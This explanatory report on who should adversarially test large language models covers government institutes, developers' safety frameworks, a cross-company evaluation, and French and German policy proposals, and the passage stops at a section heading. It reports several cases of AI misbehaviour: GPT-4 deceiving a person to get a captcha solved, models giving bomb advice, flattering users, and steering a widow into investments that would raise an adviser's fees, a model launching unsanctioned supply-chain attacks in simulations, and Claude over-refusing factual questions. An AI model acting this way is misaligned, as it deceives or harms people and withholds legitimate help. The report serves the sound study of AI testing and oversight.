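# Who should adversarially test large language models: the positions of regulators and advisory bodies

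## What is adversarial testing of a language model, and who can do it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to what a user types. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write software or explain a chemical reaction, and other companies can build it into their products. This range of uses makes a model hard to check, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of it, and some requests will be dangerous.

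In adversarial testing, a tester deliberately tries to get past a language model's safeguards, or to make it produce harmful output or show a dangerous capability, to find weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. Practitioners mostly call this red teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this definition leaves out most of what an organiser would need to know: which harms to look for, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, and what should happen to the findings.

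The term "red team" comes from the military. In the 1960s, American planners modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour called the Soviet side the red team and their own side the blue team. Computer security borrowed the term for people who study a system as an attacker would, and the field long argued over how to treat outsiders who did this. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, most companies were more likely to threaten a hacker who found a flaw than to reward one, until firms such as Google and Facebook made it normal, by the early 2010s, to pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

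Language models revived the dispute over who should do adversarial testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and users were soon posting its strange and nasty answers on social media. In May 2023, the White House announced that leading developers would let the public attack their models at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference. In October, Biden's order required developers to test their models and share the results. In May 2024, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which also requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Singh and colleagues found that by then, more and more people doubted that a team of a technology company's employees should decide alone what model behavior is acceptable.

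### One test from start to finish

In May 2025 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test in enough detail to follow its stages.

Someone first has to choose which harm to test for. In this case it was help with biological misuse, as defined by OpenAI's own policies. When organisers leave the choice vague, testers tend to pursue whatever harmful output is easiest to produce. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because the models produced it readily, so harder areas may have gone untested.

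The next step is the attack itself, which testers call elicitation. AISI's team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They worked both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI gave them things no customer gets, including versions of the model without some of its guardrails.

Somebody must then judge the output. A biologist can tell whether instructions would work, and AISI's team included biosecurity specialists. For other harms, no expert can settle the question. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races, apparently because Google had tried to stop the model from showing only white people in other settings. Singh and colleagues use the ensuing controversy to show how much people disagree about what a model should do. Feffer and colleagues advise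 organisers to set the threshold of acceptable risk before testing starts, which at least prevents them from changing it afterwards.

AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of its findings directly to OpenAI's engineers. Testers without an established relationship with a developer have a harder time reporting what they find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that the reporting channels existed.

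The developer then fixes what it can. OpenAI changed its product in some cases and its enforcement of the rules in others, and it retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. In July 2025, the American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the user's session. OpenAI says it fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

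The last step is to retest the system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the strengthened system, OpenAI strengthened it again, and the two teams met roughly once a week. By the end, beating every layer of defence took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This is AISI's assessment as relayed by OpenAI, in a post that shows the company in a good light. AISI's own short notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the deep access and describes the collaboration as successful, but gives no figures that would let readers check the improvement. One retest is also not conclusive, because outsiders may later discover new ways to draw capabilities out of a model or get round its safeguards, as AISI points out.

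### Capabilities, safeguards and audits

The question "is this model dangerous?" can mean whether the model is able to do something harmful, or whether it will do so for a stranger who keeps asking.

A capability test addresses the first. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) directed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the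 network, but declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended one.

Safeguards did not affect that result, because the testers wanted to measure the model's full ability. If a model refuses during a capability test, the tester learns nothing about its ability, which is one reason testers ask for versions without safeguards.

A safeguard test tries to defeat a model's refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Besides training the model to refuse, a developer can keep suspect users off the system, and it needs a way to keep all these defences effective as attackers learn. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so models now differ in how long an expert needs to break their safeguards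 rather than in whether it can be done. That time is rising for some models.

Neither result means much without the other. Weak safeguards are a serious problem if the model could guide a novice through dangerous biological work, but merely embarrassing if it knows no dangerous biology. Some recent tests fall outside both categories because they look for harm that nobody requested. For example, in September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models.

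An audit checks whether a company's staff followed a rule or kept a promise, such as a promise to test every model for cyber capabilities before release. The auditor finds out whether the test happened, who signed it off and where the records are, and does not have to attack the model to do so. If the rule required a test but set no standard for the result, a developer could pass the audit with a model whose safeguards an expert can break in an afternoon. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may hear less about possible vulnerabilities.

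Some security professionals define red teaming more broadly. In their trade a red team studies the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, and they find it odd to use the name for a few people typing hostile questions into a chatbot. One of them told Singh and colleagues that "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models"; it was to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment. The history of the term supports them. The distinction between testing a model and auditing a company is still worth keeping in law, because a statute can require either one without the other. The two can also support each other. Under AISI's principles, a developer should write down what its safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence (including evidence that third parties collect or assess), plan regular reassessment, and then justify in writing its view that all this is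 enough. The attacks supply part of the evidence, and an auditor can hold the company to the written justification.

### Four kinds of tester

A developer's own staff carry out internal testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), for example, describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in its web-browsing agent, so that its engineers can patch them before anyone exploits them.

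In contracted testing, the developer selects, pays or instructs an outside tester. Irregular, a firm that OpenAI counts among its "third party evaluation partners", has run exercises in which OpenAI's models had to break into computer systems to find hidden information. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported that OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations as its models grew more capable in cyber operations.

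Independent testers choose their own questions and methods, and can publish without the developer's consent. For example, the journalism outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, ran the AI Democracy Projects together. They brought in local election officials, who know better than most software engineers what voters need to be told.

A government body, or experts it appoints, carries out public testing. AISI is the obvious example. The British government founded it within its technology department in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. It chooses which models to test by their likely risk, because it lacks the staff to test them all.

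These labels describe a tester's relationship to a particular test, so the same organisation can have different labels in different tests. When AISI studied cyberattacks and jailbreaks in 2023, it brought in two private companies, Trail of Bits and Faculty AI. They were outsiders working with the state, but they would have been contracted testers if a developer had hired them. The word "independent" needs particular care. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* applies it to AISI, CAISI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator. Readers cannot tell from either use whether the tester could choose any question it liked or publish an answer that the developer would have preferred to keep quiet.

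### Five decisions inside one question

Asking who should test a model raises at least five questions: who performs the test, who chooses what to ask the model, who pays, who sees the results, and who can delay a release because of them.

The 2025 biological safeguards test divided responsibilities between AISI and OpenAI. AISI's staff, employed by the British state, chose and carried out the attacks, but OpenAI's policies defined the misuse they were looking for. OpenAI also did engineering work to give them deeper access. Both organisations saw the findings, and the public learned of them mainly from a company blog post. OpenAI decided the release dates. AISI had stated in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release.

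Rules tend to settle one of the five and leave the rest open. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Act's passage on documentation, which refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". That wording covers a company that uses only its own employees as well as one that brings in outsiders. Biden's order dealt with who should see the results. Its definition said that red teams "often" work in collaboration with developers, but did not require them to.

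Agreement among experts can mislead in the same way. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of experts from AI laboratories, academia and civil society in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This shows support for outside testing, but not necessarily for testing free of the laboratory's control, since a laboratory that commissions a test can still set the questions, hold the report and choose the release date.

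Payment is the hardest of the five to trace. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, organisers usually disclosed the cost when they recruited ordinary people through online work platforms, but not when they used subject experts. Only half of the six exercises led to the release of specific examples of harmful output, though one organiser released a full set of 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models against them. There is a good case for withholding some results, since readers could use a description of a successful attack to repeat it. AISI keeps its methods confidential to stop anyone from manipulating its tests, and publishes only a selection of its results.

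The power to delay a release is the one outsiders most often lack, even when they do the testing. Singh and colleagues found this imbalance at the public events they studied, including the one at DEF CON. The organisers invited people to attack systems that companies had already built, but gave them no direct say over systems still in development.

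## How do developers test their own models?

Developers do most adversarial testing themselves, and they also decide when a model is ready for release. The main public record of how they do both is their safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve have done so.

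Most of these frameworks describe two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company's own assessors first measure what a model can do, then check whether the safeguards are adequate. The capability tests usually cover sophisticated cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

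Developers use threat modelling to turn a broad fear into a test. They work out, usually with experts in the field, how an attack would unfold and which steps a model could make easier. Meta's framework starts with an outcome the company wants to prevent, such as software that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. It then identifies an ability that this would require and that testers can measure, in this case solving complex hacking exercises at a professional's level.

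### From the first test to the release decision

Internal testing teams usually include people who are not engineers. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told an October 2024 workshop that her team draws on staff from across the company and on outside experts in particular harms, according to a report by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Models that handle images and sound as well as text need testers with different backgrounds. Much of the work is now automated. Westerhoff's team built a free tool for this, PyRIT, and Anthropic uses a version of Claude to generate scenarios and question other models in them.

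Companies differ widely on when to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Only Anthropic set its schedule by both the calendar and growth in the computing power used for training. The South Korean company Naver promised new tests every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised them at least every six months, to find out what later training and added tools had made possible. OpenAI scored zero for committing to a schedule, although it gave the best explanation of how it draws out a model's full ability.

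Developers act on a test result only if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI, for example, set one for AI that speeds up its own development. To cross it, the AI must produce improvements as large as the step between two OpenAI model generations, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months. Few thresholds are that specific. Most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and did not define how much help to an attacker would count as meaningful.

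Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff describe capability results and planned safeguards in separate reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and can do so without the group, though a board committee may reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally and publishing a long explanation. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. In September 2025 it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who reviews its decisions.

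### The outsiders OpenAI brings in

Developers also invite outsiders to help test their models. Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, told the October 2024 workshop that the company used three forms of outside evaluation and argued that it needed all three.

OpenAI recruits people to its Red Teaming Network to look for new risks and stress-test its systems. Their findings become the basis for new tests. This is contracted testing, since OpenAI chooses the testers and assigns their task.

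Specialist assessments bring in expertise on a single subject. Ahmad cited OpenAI's partnerships with AI safety institutes, which are public testers when they belong to a government. A private laboratory that OpenAI chose for its knowledge of biology would be a contracted tester.

The third form is research into better ways to evaluate models. OpenAI paid for some of this research, including work on how the public could help decide how AI systems behave, although this form sounds the most independent. OpenAI's collaboration with Stanford University on the university's own set of tests, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, comes closer to independence, but the workshop account does not make clear how much control OpenAI had. Ahmad said that the field lacked a clear way to tell which evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

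### Why the developer is well placed to test

A developer's staff can attack a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, while it is still being trained and is relatively easy to change. They can also use methods that most outsiders can't. Feffer and colleagues found that companies using one language model to attack another usually need full access to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and enough computing power to retrain it.

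Knowledge of the system matters too. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and few outsiders could have been better qualified. But Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic's team had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their tools did not work well with the interface it required. They also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Both companies declined to make exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better.

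Internal teams may also find much of what a capable outsider would find. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's favourable results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. OpenAI wrote this after seeing Anthropic's results, so it is weaker evidence than a list of known faults published beforehand would have been.

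An outsider can report that a model flatters its users or helps them plan a crime, but only the developer can retrain it. OpenAI says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, did much better on both problems. A company that relied only on outsiders would have to wait for their report before starting on the next version.

### Where self-testing goes wrong

None of this removes the conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told the same workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have had a good technical reason to drop them, but it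 was free to remove limits it had to meet itself.

Selective reporting is harder to judge from outside, because each company chooses what to describe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. These gaps make the results hard to compare and show that fuller reports were possible, though they don't necessarily mean that anyone hid a bad result. Bowman and colleagues also acknowledge that companies like theirs do much of the research on testing models for harmful tendencies and publish it late or not at all.

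There is less evidence of the pressure to release on time. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Nobody outside xAI can say whether a deadline was the cause. Other companies have written allowances for competitive pressure into their rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without them, on the reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic promised that it would then admit the overall danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance to its framework later that year. These clauses respond to a real problem, since a careful company that holds back may achieve nothing except losing customers to a careless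 one. But if every company sets its safeguards by what its rivals do, they can all lower their standards together.

### What companies promise about outside checks

Letting outsiders check the work is one way to address these faults. SaferAI's study shows how far companies had committed to that. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

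Four of the criteria concern the role of outsiders in testing. Vetting means independent experts review the company's methods, and replication means they repeat its tests or run them in its place. A fifth criterion is whether the company promises to let outside testers write their reports without interference. Each weight in the table is a criterion's share of its own small group.

| Commitment | Weight in its group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest score | Companies at 0% |
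|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of capability tests | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% (G42, Magic) | 6 of 12 |
| Replication of capability tests | 15% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 50% (Anthropic) | 5 of 12 |
| Vetting of safeguard checks | 30% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% (OpenAI) | 8 of 12 |
| Replication of safeguard tests | 30% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% (Anthropic) | 8 of 12 |
| No interference with outside findings | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12 of 12 |

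Even the better scores reflect limited commitments. OpenAI earned its 50% for outside audits of information security, which protects models from theft, but made no equivalent promise about its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic earned 50% for replication of safeguard tests because it undertook to share its test materials publicly, which helps outsiders but does not oblige the company to give them access.

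The weights also limit how much the overall ranking reflects a company's openness to outside testing. The four vetting and replication criteria make up only 4.5% of the total score, and non-interference about 0.2%. A company could promise nothing on any of the five and lose fewer than five points. The separate scores are a better measure of that openness.

Companies were readier to promise audits. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its commitment to annual external audits, and Anthropic scored 75% for a review by outsiders roughly once a year. Anthropic limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor on those terms could confirm that Anthropic had followed its testing procedure without judging whether the tests were any good. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.)

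These scores measure written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse. OpenAI committed to using outside safeguard testers only if it thought them necessary and good ones were available, yet in 2025 it let the British institute attack its biological safeguards for months. xAI committed in February 2025 to outside red teaming of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. A company can stop voluntary testing when it becomes inconvenient.

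### The industry's position on third parties

The Frontier Model Forum described its members' approach in August 2025. The Forum says a company's internal team carries out the assessment, and outsiders can "complement and support" it at either stage. It gives three reasons for bringing them in: to confirm the company's findings, to make the results more robust by using independent methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks.

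The purpose of an outside assessment affects what it is likely to examine. An outsider asked to confirm a developer's claim may never look at a danger the developer did not consider. One who supplies missing expertise is more likely to change the question. For all three purposes, the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and leaves that judgement to the developer. This is much weaker than the expert support for commissioning outside red teams before every powerful release, and the Forum's members are the companies under test. The Forum does concede that independent methods can add something to an internal result.

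### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All these models were already on the market. The testers used the same interface that software developers use, and each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

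Anthropic looked for the worst things a model might try to do, however unlikely the situation, by having a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another Claude model scored the replies, usually without being given the name of the model under test. For misuse, the scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues regard the absolute figures as meaningless and rely only on clear differences between models.

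Bowman and colleagues found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests much more readily when the instructions set up for the conversation encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making bombs and attacking sporting events, often after a simple request. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 recommended that a financial adviser move a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility into investments that included cryptocurrency and funds using borrowed money, which would have roughly tripled the adviser's fees. Every model except o3, Claude included, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it agreed with or praised users when it should not have. The researchers judged none of the models egregiously misaligned.

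OpenAI's results for Claude were also mixed. The Claude models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when users tried to override them, but gave way to jailbreaks more often than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that tested whether models invent facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them considerably less useful. Some of these comparisons were uneven. OpenAI's red teamers developed one set of hostile conversations against OpenAI's own models, then replayed the prompts to Claude, which might have had different weak points. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

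A competitor testing a developer's models has expert staff and a full set of tests, does not depend on the developer for income, and can choose questions the developer would not have asked. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and other odd behaviour went beyond OpenAI's own areas of focus. But a rival might also profit from finding something embarrassing. In this case, each company's own models were also being tested, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps a reason to be gentle. They showed each other their results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

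Competition also limits the arrangement, because a company has good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its rival. Anthropic did not have access to GPT-5 during the tests, although OpenAI was about to launch it. The findings could help both companies improve later models, but they came too late to affect the release of the ones tested. Two companies with similar research interests may also overlook the same dangers. OpenAI said government institutes such as AISI and CAISI could make such exercises easier to repeat through shared tools and standards.

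### The charge of "security theater"

The best-known criticism of developers' testing appeared in 2024, after leading companies had promised the White House that they would have their models attacked before release. Feffer and colleagues asked in their title whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They studied exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, along with the public event at DEF CON, and read comments that companies and others had sent to the American standards agency NIST. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to offering such a vague practice as an answer to every safety concern. In their view, this did more to reassure regulators than to solve the problem. The Frontier Model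 Forum, an industry body, had conceded in 2023 that the meaning of "red teaming" was unclear.

Testing has become less vague since then. Most of the frameworks are newer than the criticism, and they at least name particular dangers and link them loosely to thresholds. Several developers now publish long accounts of their tests, and Anthropic has released some of its testing tools. Government institutes have broken safeguards that companies then had to strengthen. The European Union and California have begun to give the frameworks legal weight, so a company that ignores its own framework may face legal consequences.

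*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers' safety practices are often out of line with established risk management, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. In SaferAI's study, nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a process to find kinds of risk they had not already thought of. OpenAI had promised a team for that purpose in an earlier version of its framework. None of the twelve had set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed, so a company can run a demanding test, publish the result and still decide afterwards whether the model has passed.

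## What have national advisory bodies recommended?

In February 2023, Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister responsible for digital affairs, asked the national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) for advice on language models. The committee, made up of academics, lawyers, engineers and people from industry, had worked since December 2019 under France's older bioethics committee. It replied with Opinion 7, *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), which it adopted on 30 June. The opinion contains 22 non-binding recommendations, ten for people who design and study the models and twelve for those who govern them.

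The committee's working group heard from seven people: three who worked for the French state, one for the body that provides national supercomputing, two for Google and one for Hugging Face, which hosts open models. None came from an organisation that specialised in testing models, though Britain's institute did not yet exist.

### Recommendation C8

CNPEN dealt with adversarial testing in recommendation C8, on the premise that nobody can predict everything a large model will do. Some abilities are missing from small models but appear unplanned in larger ones, and the committee calls these emergent behaviours. Its example is an unrefined version of GPT-4 that told a person online it was visually impaired in order to get a captcha solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors). Researchers disagree about whether such abilities arrive suddenly, and the committee's footnotes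 cite a paper on whether they are a mirage. The case for testing before release is much the same either way, because the developer did not foresee the behaviour.

Under C8, designers must study emergent behaviour before they release a foundation model, the committee's term for a large model that others can build on. They may have an independent team run adversarial tests. The test results must be published at the same time as the model.

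This wording leaves a gap because the committee mentions adversarial tests only as something the optional team would do, then requires publication of the results of "these tests". On a strict reading, a developer that studied its model without outsiders and without attacking it would not have to publish anything. The committee probably did not intend this, because in C5, on bias, it told designers to run standard test sets and publish the results with the model, and made neither step optional.

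C8 also makes no exception for results that would help an attacker, so a developer that followed it exactly would publish any working jailbreak from its tests on the day its model went on sale. This is odd, because elsewhere in the opinion the committee compares releasing open models to biological research that could be misused to do harm.

CNPEN had a better argument for outside testers than any it used in C8. Developers add filters to their models and pay people to rate answers according to written instructions. Both steps build in social values that depend on the designers and on whoever tests the system. CNPEN complained that this process was "ni transparent ni vérifié" (neither transparent nor checked), and more testing by the same designers would do little to fix that. Yet the committee left the independent team optional and did not explain why. In recommendation G8, it held the companies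 that supply and deploy the models legally responsible for them, so it may also have wanted those companies to run the tests.

### "Possibly" or "eventually"?

In the original French, the independent team is optional. Designers are to study emergent behaviour "éventuellement en faisant appel à une équipe indépendante", where *éventuellement* means "possibly" or "if need be". Toloka's *Securing the Future*, an undated blog post from a company that sells red teaming, wrongly uses "eventually" instead, reporting that the committee stressed adversarial testing by developers and "eventually" by independent teams.

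The mistake changes the committee's advice. The English post implies that the committee wanted independent testing eventually, with developers doing the testing until outsiders were ready, and a government could base a timetable on that. The French text has no later stage, so a developer can comply with C8 without ever bringing in outside testers.

The committee's own translation, CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), translates the adverb correctly, as "possibly with an independent team", but introduces a smaller difference. The French version of C8 uses *doivent* ("must") for both the studies and their publication, while in the English version designers "should" study the model and the results "must" be public. Someone who read only the English might conclude that the committee cared more about disclosure than about testing.

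The French text of C5 again uses *doivent* twice, but the translators reversed their earlier choice, writing that designers "must" test for bias and that the results "should" be public. The variation looks accidental, so any argument based on the strength of the committee's verbs has to use the French.

### What the committee wanted besides tests

Developers usually respond to a dangerous test result by restricting the model, and CNPEN was wary of too much restriction. Under C2, limits on a model must be reasonable and proportionate to proven risks ("risques avérés"). CNPEN added that designers should not alter a model's language more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons".

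C2 and C8 are compatible when a test proves that a risk is real, but harder to reconcile when the test shows only that something could go wrong. Suppose a specialist spends two days on a model and extracts part of a recipe for a poison, and nobody is known to have done this outside the test. The developer could cite C2 as a reason to leave the model as it is, and a critic could answer that the test itself proved the risk. The committee did not say how much evidence makes a risk proven, so a developer working alone would decide that for itself.

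In G3, the committee also proposed new public bodies: a platform for pooling experience and an "agence de contrôle", which the English version calls a "monitoring agency". The French term can describe a body with stronger powers than the watching and reporting that "monitoring" suggests. In the same opinion, CNPEN uses "autorités de contrôle" for the Italian and German data protection authorities, whose investigations had found that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were breaking European privacy law. An agency of that kind could in principle demand access to a model.

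Nothing else in G3 suggests that the committee had such an agency in mind. The recommendation is about recording good and bad practice in the use of generative AI and sharing the results with everyone in the field. It gives the agency no powers and no role in testing models. In G1 the committee called for a "sovereign" centre for research and training on AI and society. That centre might in time have produced qualified testers, but the committee did not give it the job of testing models either. Even with both institutions, developers would still have decided whether to bring in an outside tester.

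CNPEN's recommendation G7 came closest to proposing a legal duty. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the committee wanted the law to treat foundation models on the market as high-risk systems, the most strictly regulated category that the draft permitted. Companies would still have been in charge of much of the checking because, as CNPEN noted, the draft relied on them to declare their own compliance and did not require them to obtain permission first. The committee did not count an open model under a non-commercial licence as being on the market, but still wanted its designers to evaluate it and be transparent about it. European lawmakers later wrote separate rules for general-purpose models instead.

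CNPEN's press release of 5 July 2023 gave these points little weight. It said only that the committee "tend à considérer" (tends to regard) marketed models as high-risk, whereas the opinion says it is necessary to do so. The release cites nine of the ten recommendations for designers by number but omits C8, and someone who read only the release would not learn that the committee had a view on adversarial testing. The omission may be careless, since several of the release's numbers for the governance recommendations do not match those in the opinion.

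CNPEN warmly supported one form of outside testing, publishing the model so that everyone can examine it. The committee was convinced that language models benefit from openness, partly because many researchers working together find security flaws faster. Independent testers can examine an open model without an invitation from the developer. However, they can start only when attackers can, and the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. The committee knew this, and in G6 it made open release conditional on the designers' awareness of how others might misuse the model.

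The committee also described the opposite policy, which is to delay release. In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, so it held back the full version until a rival matched its performance about six months later. According to the committee, OpenAI cited the same danger when it delayed GPT-4 by more than six months to build filters. A delay of that length would give an outside team time to test the model, but under C8 the developer decides whether to use it that way.

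### ZEW's plan for a market in testing

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 paper by the German researchers Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposes making the independent tester a fixed part of the system. They wrote it for ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. ZEW is not an official advisory body, and a regional foundation funded the research. The paper is included here because it addresses the same question as the French opinion in far more detail.

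Rehse and colleagues timed their recommendations to influence the codes of practice and technical standards that would set out the details of adversarial testing under the AI Act. The European Parliament had approved the Act in March 2024, but nobody had yet written these documents. Rehse and colleagues wanted them to call for testing by independent third parties as well as by developers, and wanted each exercise to have a defined goal, clear roles with suitable incentives, and a standard form of report.

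Rehse and colleagues drew on market design, the branch of economics that works out rules for an exchange, such as an auction, so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a useful result. Here, that result is reliable information about how a model behaves. Getting it requires trying many inputs and observing the outputs, because reading the program or its training data is not enough. Rehse and colleagues praised developers for already doing this, but objected that each company chose how to reward its testers and what to report afterwards, which "invites cherry-picking" of both. They also objected that there was no shared method that would let anyone compare two models, and no goal to show when a model had been tested enough.

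The possible inputs to a language model are practically endless, so no test can rule out unwanted behaviour. Rehse and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how difficult it is to elicit such behaviour in a particular context of use. The context matters because invented facts are welcome in a short story but unacceptable in political news. Difficulty means the effort a tester needs, which an organiser can estimate from the money spent or the skill of the people involved. The test would estimate the likelihood of unwanted behaviour at each level of effort. A regulator could then decide how much risk is acceptable, as regulators do for other products. For instance, it might accept a model if only a well-funded specialist could elicit the behaviour, but reject it if an amateur could.

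This is a sensible measure of safeguards, and the British institute now compares models similarly, by how long an expert needs to break their safeguards. It is less useful for measuring capabilities, because a well-defended model could get the same score as one with no dangerous capabilities. That difference matters once someone removes the safeguards. Rehse and colleagues partly allow for this by defining red teaming broadly, to include attempts to alter a model's parameters or steal the model, as well as hostile questions.

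### Four roles and a price for each discovery

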